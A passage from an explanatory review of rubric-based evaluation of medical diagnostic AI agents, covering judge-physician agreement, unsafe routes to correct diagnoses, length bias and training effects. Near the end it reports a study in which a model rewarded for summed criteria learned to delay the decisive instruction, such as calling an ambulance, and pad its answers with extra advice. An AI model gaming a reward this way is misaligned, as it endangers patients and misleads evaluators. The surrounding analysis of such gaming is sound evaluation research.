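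Scores from the bank agreed well with those of a panel of six experts (kappa 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an older method that rates answers on general principles). Agreement was lower (0.72) for questions about symptoms, which are the closest to diagnosis. Only one of the six experts was a physician, and the panel overlapped slightly with the one that built the bank. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the selection step may leave out rare but safety-critical criteria. If it left out the criterion on blood typing for Agent A's patient, the score would not reflect whether the agent had met it.

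The bank helped improve answers, unlike most of the generated rubrics in the editing test. When Gemini and GPT-5.4 models revised their answers using its feedback, their scores on difficult HealthBench questions rose by 19% to 66% in relative terms. Human curation may explain the difference, but the models and questions also differed from those in the editing test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

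A bank for DiagBench could include conditional criteria, such as "if the patient has abdominal pain and could be pregnant, the agent orders a pregnancy test before any CT scan." Physicians would write that criterion once, and it would apply to every such patient. They would still need to write case-specific criteria for unusual combinations of problems.

### What is lost when no physician writes

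If language models write the criteria, judge the answers and act as the agent, all three may overlook the same things. Suppose a case has ten important steps and the agent misses three. A rubric that contains seven of the ten, chosen independently of the agent's mistakes, would catch about two of the three omissions on average. If the rubric instead leaves out the same three steps, it would catch none, and the agent would score 100%. The judge would not correct this, because it only checks the criteria it receives.

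The editing test gives some evidence of such shared blind spots, since the generated criteria rarely helped with what the physicians found missing. The models in that test came from four companies, so having a different developer's model write the criteria only partly solves the problem. Physicians have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to match the agent's.

None of the studies tested model-written criteria on diagnostic trajectories. *PatientAgentBench* comes closest to grading a trajectory with a shared bank.

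| Work | Source of the criteria | What they grade |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Physicians, for each case | Diagnostic trajectories |
| *PatientAgentBench* | A shared bank, with clinicians' rules for safety and urgency | Conversations with tool use |
| Shah and colleagues | Clinicians and o3, separately | Clinical notes |
| Chen and colleagues | A model with medical search | Chat replies |
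| Skalnes and colleagues | Three models, from the question alone | Chat replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | A shared bank from a mixed panel | Replies from health assistants |

DiagBench would be a good place to run the missing test of whether model-written criteria change the ranking of systems, because 399 of its cases already have physicians' criteria. At o3's price, a model could write a second set for about $8, and judging all 14 systems against it would cost roughly another $230. The team could then compare the two rankings and ask physicians to examine only the criteria that the two sets don't share.

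If the model's criteria proved good enough, one physician could complete a model's draft of the criteria for each of the remaining 1,858 cases. At 15 minutes a case, this would take about 465 hours instead of 1,858 hours. The physician should list the essential steps before opening the draft, to avoid being influenced by it.

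## Whether a higher score means better and safer diagnosis

Even if a judge model always agreed with physicians, its scores would only show how many of a rubric's criteria an agent met. A higher score means better and safer diagnosis only if the criteria cover what matters to the patient and the agent doesn't earn points by means other than good diagnosis.

### What the rubric score adds to accuracy

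On DiagBench's cases from outside the hospital archive, DiagAgent diagnoses 63.8% of patients correctly and Claude-4-Sonnet 60.1%. The confidence intervals overlap, so accuracy alone barely separates the two. Their weighted rubric scores are much further apart, at 50.3% and 39.1%.

Little of that 11-point gap can come from the diagnosis itself. In the rubric for the man with the infected leg, naming the right disease earns 10 of the 54 points, or 19%. If that share is typical, a 3.7-point lead in accuracy adds only about 0.7 points to the rubric score. The rest must come mostly from criteria about the work-up. However, accuracy was measured on all 1,507 cases and the rubric score on only 300 of them, so the difference in samples may also explain some of the gap.

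Qiu and colleagues name the runner-up on the rubrics for each source, and their tables give its accuracy.

| Cases | Second on the rubrics | DiagAgent's lead in accuracy | DiagAgent's lead on the rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case reports | Claude-4-Sonnet | 4.8 points | 10.7 points |
| Outpatient notes | GPT-4o | 17.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Synthetic patients | DeepSeek-v3 | 8.8 points | 20.0 points |

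Claude diagnosed 76.1% of the synthetic patients correctly, almost the same as DiagAgent's 76.4%. But Claude ranked below second place on the rubrics for these patients, so its rubric score must be at least 20 points lower than DiagAgent's. The rubrics clearly measure something that accuracy does not, but it may not be clinical judgement, because DiagAgent also ordered twice as many of the tests on the reference path, and physicians wrote the criteria after reading that path.

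DiagAgent scores only 32.9% on the hospital cases. The paper reports that it leads Claude, the runner-up, by 7.1 points, and that it leads Qwen3-235B, described as the strongest single model, by more than 8 points. These statements can't both be right, because the smaller lead over Claude would mean that Claude outscored Qwen3-235B. The paper's tables list every system's accuracy but not its rubric score, so readers can't tell which statement is wrong.

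### Whether the agent or the rubric is at fault

DiagAgent's accuracy is nearly the same on the hospital cases as on the others, but its rubric score is 17 points lower. This fits Qiu and colleagues' explanation that the criteria give points for treatment the agent never learned to recommend. Emergency and intensive-care patients need urgent treatment far more often than outpatients do.

Training can't be the whole reason, though, because every system was told to give only a current diagnosis, one further test and the reason for it. That is the role of an adviser on diagnosis, but the physicians wrote their criteria for a doctor in charge of a patient.

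Treatment being out of scope is also only a partial excuse, because recognising an emergency is part of diagnosis. A radiologist who sees a ruptured aorta on a scan is expected to phone the treating doctor, even though the radiologist won't operate. In the printed case of ruptured ectopic pregnancy, the ultrasound showed a mass beside the womb surrounded by fluid. DiagAgent then ordered a blood count, which returned a haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 16.9%, less than half the normal minimum of 36%. In its next message, DiagAgent called this anaemia and asked for a clotting test. The test was reasonable, but the message didn't convey that the woman might die within the hour.

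Separate scores for diagnosis and treatment would resolve most of this problem. A hospital that wants an agent to advise its emergency doctors could accept a low treatment score because a doctor is already at the bedside, but a company planning to let an agent handle patients alone could not.

### Right diagnoses reached by unsafe routes

A weighted average can't show how often an agent put a patient at risk, because good steps offset dangerous ones. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, by Chen and colleagues, measures this frequency directly. It replays cases one decision at a time, using 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV and 108 teaching cases from a public benchmark called ASCENT. At each of the 1,298 decision points, the AI system proposes diagnoses, tests and treatment, and recommends whether the patient should stay or go home.

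The judge model rates the clinical validity and potential harm of each decision by the decision's worst part. The team calls a decision potentially unsafe if it reaches level 2 on the harm scale, which means a credible risk of clinically significant harm, such as a delayed treatment or an avoidable complication. Level 3 means a credible risk of death, permanent disability or irreversible organ injury.

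Physicians then corrected the judge's figures. The team drew 300 of the 1,289 trajectories, taking more of those that the judge had flagged. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds, from a pool of ten, rated every decision in each trajectory, and the median rating counted. When they differed widely, as on about a quarter of the decisions, one of three senior physicians decided. The corrected rate is

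unsafe-route rate = Σ wⱼEⱼUⱼ / Σ wⱼEⱼ

where Eⱼ is 1 if trajectory j ended in an acceptable diagnosis, Uⱼ is 1 if any earlier decision was potentially unsafe, and wⱼ is the number of trajectories that the sampled one stands for. If the team drew 10 of 40 similar trajectories, each of the 10 has a weight of 4.

The table covers only trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, with 95% intervals in brackets.

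| Source | Decision points per case | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% (42.9 to 66.9) | 24.8% (16.3 to 36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% (59.5 to 87.5) | 51.0% (34.9 to 66.9) |
| ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% (25.8 to 55.3) | 24.3% (18.5 to 32.0) |

In the Chinese hospital's cases, more than half of the correct diagnoses came after a decision that could have seriously harmed the patient. For 11.3% of them, the potential harm was severe. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent (42% of the failures physicians recorded), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15%). The share of risky decisions also rose during the stay, from 23% at admission to 29% at the last decision before discharge.

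The more accurate systems were not always safer. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct diagnoses more often followed a potentially unsafe decision. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 91.6% of the hospital trajectories, and an estimated 35.2% of those included such a decision.

Case length exaggerates the differences between sources, because a single bad decision makes a trajectory count as unsafe and longer cases have more chances to fail. If every decision before the last one carried the same independent risk, the three rates would correspond to roughly 19%, 26% and 26% of decisions, so the figures of 76% for MIMIC-IV and 40% for ASCENT may reflect about the same risk per decision. The systems tested also differ, because the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only on the Chinese hospital's cases. But case length doesn't fully explain the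 unsafe decisions, because in the Chinese hospital's cases, 40.5% of the correct trajectories already had a potentially unsafe decision among their first two.

Chen and colleagues also ran the hospital cases with all the test results visible from the start. The judge rated 77.8% of final diagnoses acceptable, compared with 77.4% when results arrived in stages. But the share of trajectories with an unacceptable decision, which a benchmark that scored only final diagnoses would not measure, rose from 55.3% to 88.7%. This was largely because the systems justified early decisions with results that did not yet exist.

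### How far to trust the harm ratings

Physicians and the judge agreed fairly well on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (kappa 0.54) but poorly on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (0.21). The judge marked 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the physicians marked 23.5%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the judge's errors. Chance agreement would be 50%, so a kappa of 0.21 corresponds to raw agreement of about 60%. Out of 100 decisions, the judge and the physicians would both call about 17 unsafe. The judge would raise about 33 false alarms and miss six or seven of the 23 or 24 decisions the physicians called unsafe, which is more than a quarter. Its overcaution would be tolerable only if it caught nearly all of them.

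Using the judge's ratings alone would have raised the headline unsafe-route rate for the five single models on the hospital cases from 55.2% to 77.0%.

The physicians' figure of 55% is also uncertain. Agreement among the three annotators on the harm scale was only 0.23 by Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.63 for the final diagnosis. In a separate pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Their agreement was 0.16 on whether an error was potentially unsafe and 0.04 on whether it was clinically unacceptable, where 0 is chance. The three senior physicians who settled disputes were also co-authors who had defined the criteria. Another team of clinicians could reasonably arrive at 40% or 70%, but 5% would be surprising, since omitted urgent treatment and early discharge are familiar dangers.

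### Repairing one error can introduce another

Developers often use a low score to find and fix a fault. Chen and colleagues tested what happens after a fault is found. They froze 150 cases at the point where a system made its first serious error, then let the same system continue over the next two decision points with different kinds of feedback.

When told only that its decision had been rejected, the system corrected the error in 24.8% of cases, barely more than the 24.0% it corrected with no feedback. Explaining the problem, the right action and the reason raised the correction rate to 73.6%. But the system then made a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision in 30.2% of the cases with a full explanation, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. Only 39.6% of the explained cases ended with the error repaired, a defensible decision and no new danger.

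Faulty advice explains little of this, because annotators found that only 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. The team suspects that systems kept following a correction after new results had made it outdated. An agent can therefore go from failing a rubric criterion to meeting it without the patient being any safer. Its score would rise unless other criteria covered the new mistake.

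### Thoroughness is not expertise

Checklists have a long-standing weakness as measures of skill. If each standard question earns a point, a careful student who asks them all will score higher than a specialist who recognises the disease from two findings and acts at once.

Giving critical criteria more weight is the usual way to keep success on minor ones from hiding serious failures, and it helps. According to Jiang and colleagues' review of rubrics for clinical reasoning, *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* graded written answers to five deliberately difficult tasks and found that the models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. More than half of the critical criteria were not met by any model. Suppose a rubric has four minor criteria worth 1 point each, which a model meets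 85% of the time, and one critical criterion worth 5 points, which it meets 37% of the time. The unweighted score would be 75% and the weighted score 58%. The lower score reflects much of the problem, but a reader who saw only 58% still wouldn't know that the model usually missed the most important criterion.

Qiu and colleagues test only AI systems on DiagBench, so nobody knows what a good doctor would score. DiagAgent's 50.3% would be impressive if specialists averaged 55%, but poor if they averaged 95%. Medical students, junior doctors and specialists could easily be tested on the same cases. If DiagBench rewards expertise, their scores should rise with experience.

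Other tests do compare people with different levels of experience. In the Script Concordance Test, test-takers read a case and a possible diagnosis, then judge how much more or less likely one new finding makes that diagnosis. Markers compare their answers with those of an expert panel. Jiang and colleagues describe a 750-question version in which scores rose with clinical expertise across students, residents and senior physicians. The ten language models tested did worse on it than on ordinary medical exams and chose the most extreme answers too often. A test like this can't grade a whole work-up, but it could show whether agents with high rubric scores also revise the likelihood of a diagnosis sensibly.

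### When another route is just as good

Physicians often disagree about what to do next without any of them being wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that management decisions in particular often have several defensible answers. If a rubric gives credit for only one test at one point in the case, a doctor who chose another good test will lose points.

Results for the synthetic patients in DiagBench hint that this affects rankings. DeepSeek-v3 generated the reference paths for these patients without any doctor's decisions to follow. It came second on their rubrics, although Claude, Qwen3-235B and two agent systems diagnosed the patients more accurately. DeepSeek-v3 may have gained from criteria that reflected its own habits, but the evidence is weak because the two agent systems also run on DeepSeek-v3 and did not come second.

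Careful wording can remove much of the problem. A criterion can require "a test that would confirm or exclude pregnancy" without naming one. Chen and colleagues also use a middle rating for decisions that are reasonable practice but not the best choice.

Some disagreement will remain. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that graders resolve disputes about matters of fact, such as whether a note kept an emergency instruction. They suggest that reports show the range of views on questions that are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a note is complete enough. They cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor raised warnings and three specialists decided which ones mattered. The specialists read the same transcripts and used the same guidelines, but their agreement was only slight to fair. DiagBench could give less weight to criteria that physicians disagree about in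 this way, or exclude them from the total.

### Results that no laboratory produced

DiagAgent was trained in DiagGym, the simulator used to produce all of DiagBench's rubric scores, so it might score well because it has learned how DiagGym behaves. Qiu and colleagues partly address this concern by evaluating single steps on real records.

With real test results, DiagAgent keeps a large lead on the hospital cases. It suggests a test that the doctors went on to order 68.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the next best system. On the published case reports, the lead nearly disappears. DiagAgent's suggestions match 52.0% of the time, compared with 51.8% for Llama 3.3, and its final diagnoses are right in 88.9% of cases, compared with 88.6% for Baichuan-M1, a medical model. In the simulator, DiagAgent leads on the same reports by 4.4 points in accuracy and 10.7 on the rubrics.

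That doesn't prove that the simulator inflates the score. Answering single questions about a record requires less of the planning that the team trained DiagAgent to do. But the case reports are the hardest and most recent patients in the benchmark, and DiagAgent has no clear advantage on them when it is given real evidence. A judge could apply some of the criteria, such as those about the first test or the response to a particular result, to single steps on real records. If DiagAgent kept its rubric lead there, there would be much less reason to worry that the simulator inflates its score.

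Chen and colleagues avoid invented results by replaying each case as it was recorded, but this means a system gets no result when it asks for a better test than the doctors ordered. Each method can detect things the other misses, so agreement between them would be more convincing than a high score on either.

### Longer answers collect more points

Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that judge models tend to score long answers higher. Each extra sentence is also another chance to meet a criterion. Length could therefore raise scores even with a perfect judge, because most of DiagBench's printed criteria give points for including something.

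DiagAgent has more chances to earn points than the other systems. It averages 6.9 turns on the cases outside the hospital archive, compared with 3.7 for Claude, and in each turn it gives a provisional diagnosis and a reason for the next test. An agent that mentions eight diseases over seven turns will probably name the one that a criterion requires it to rule out.

However, length alone doesn't guarantee a high rank. DeepSeek-v3 came second on the synthetic patients with an average of 2.5 turns, and only two of the fourteen systems stopped sooner. On the hospital cases, both candidates for second place, Claude and Qwen3-235B, used fewer turns than Llama 3.3 and three other models. Turns are only a rough guide to length, since a system can write a great deal in one turn, and Qiu and colleagues don't report word counts for the trajectories they graded.

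The team could rescore DiagAgent with its trajectories cut off after the fourth turn to see how much of its lead comes from later turns. It could also add criteria that subtract points for needless tests and unsupported diagnoses, so that saying more could lower the score.

### Scores that guide development

A score becomes less informative once people try to raise it. DiagBench's rubric score is a more independent test of DiagAgent than F1, because F1 formed part of the agent's reward and the rubrics played no part in its training. During training, the agent earned 1 point for a correct diagnosis, up to 0.5 for matching the reference path and 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns. The judge also differed, since Qwen2.5-72B checked the matches during training and GPT-4o judged the benchmark.

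That independence would end if a team trained a model on the 3,318 criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two studies of written medical answers that show what can go wrong. In one, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without a rubric rated them lower for factual correctness. In the other, the model was rewarded for the sum of the criteria it met, and it learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up for the lost points with additional advice. When judged on physicians' criteria that the team had kept out of training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's.

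Choosing between versions by their scores has a milder form of the same effect. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points too high on average, and the team will believe it has found an improvement. Testing on new cases can reveal this error, but not a bias in the judge that favours the same prompt each time.

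Improvement on one measure can also hide a decline on another. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a second judge from a different model family. Correct diagnoses also fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

The recommended test compares the new version with the one it would replace, using sealed cases that played no part in development. The assessors should not know which version they are reading or how the judge scored it, and the team should set the required result in advance. Cases are no longer sealed once their results influence the next revision. A quarter of DiagBench's 399 rubrics could be held back for this purpose, though about 100 cases would be enough to detect only fairly large differences.

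### From scores to patients

Older medical prediction tools face a harder test than any rubric because their predictions can be compared with what happened to patients instead of with opinions. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an American surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients at 393 hospitals. It uses 21 facts known before the operation to predict death and complications, and its developers could check those predictions against the outcomes in the records.

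DiagBench offers no such comparison, because no patient has been treated on the advice of an agent it tested. Chen and colleagues come closer to patient safety, but they rate only what could happen if someone followed a recommendation. The two studies of training on rubrics did not measure harm to patients either. In all these studies, a higher score means that a trajectory or an answer comes closer to what some physicians consider good practice. This is useful to know, but it does not measure what happens to patients.

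Patient outcomes also depend on the people using the system. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record, so clinicians evidently stopped or changed the other 48. They also cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not in itself improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. A safer agent could therefore make little difference in a clinic where staff already catch its mistakes, and a high-scoring agent could still do harm if tired staff accept whatever it proposes.

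Researchers could start by scoring doctors' past work-ups, which would put no patients at risk. MIMIC-IV contains both the tests that doctors ordered and their patients' outcomes. Physicians could write criteria from the opening accounts alone, and a judge could apply them to the doctors' work-ups. The team could then check whether patients with higher-scoring work-ups had fewer missed diagnoses or deaths. The analysis would have to adjust for how ill each patient was on arrival, since the sickest patients often have the most thorough work-ups and the worst outcomes.
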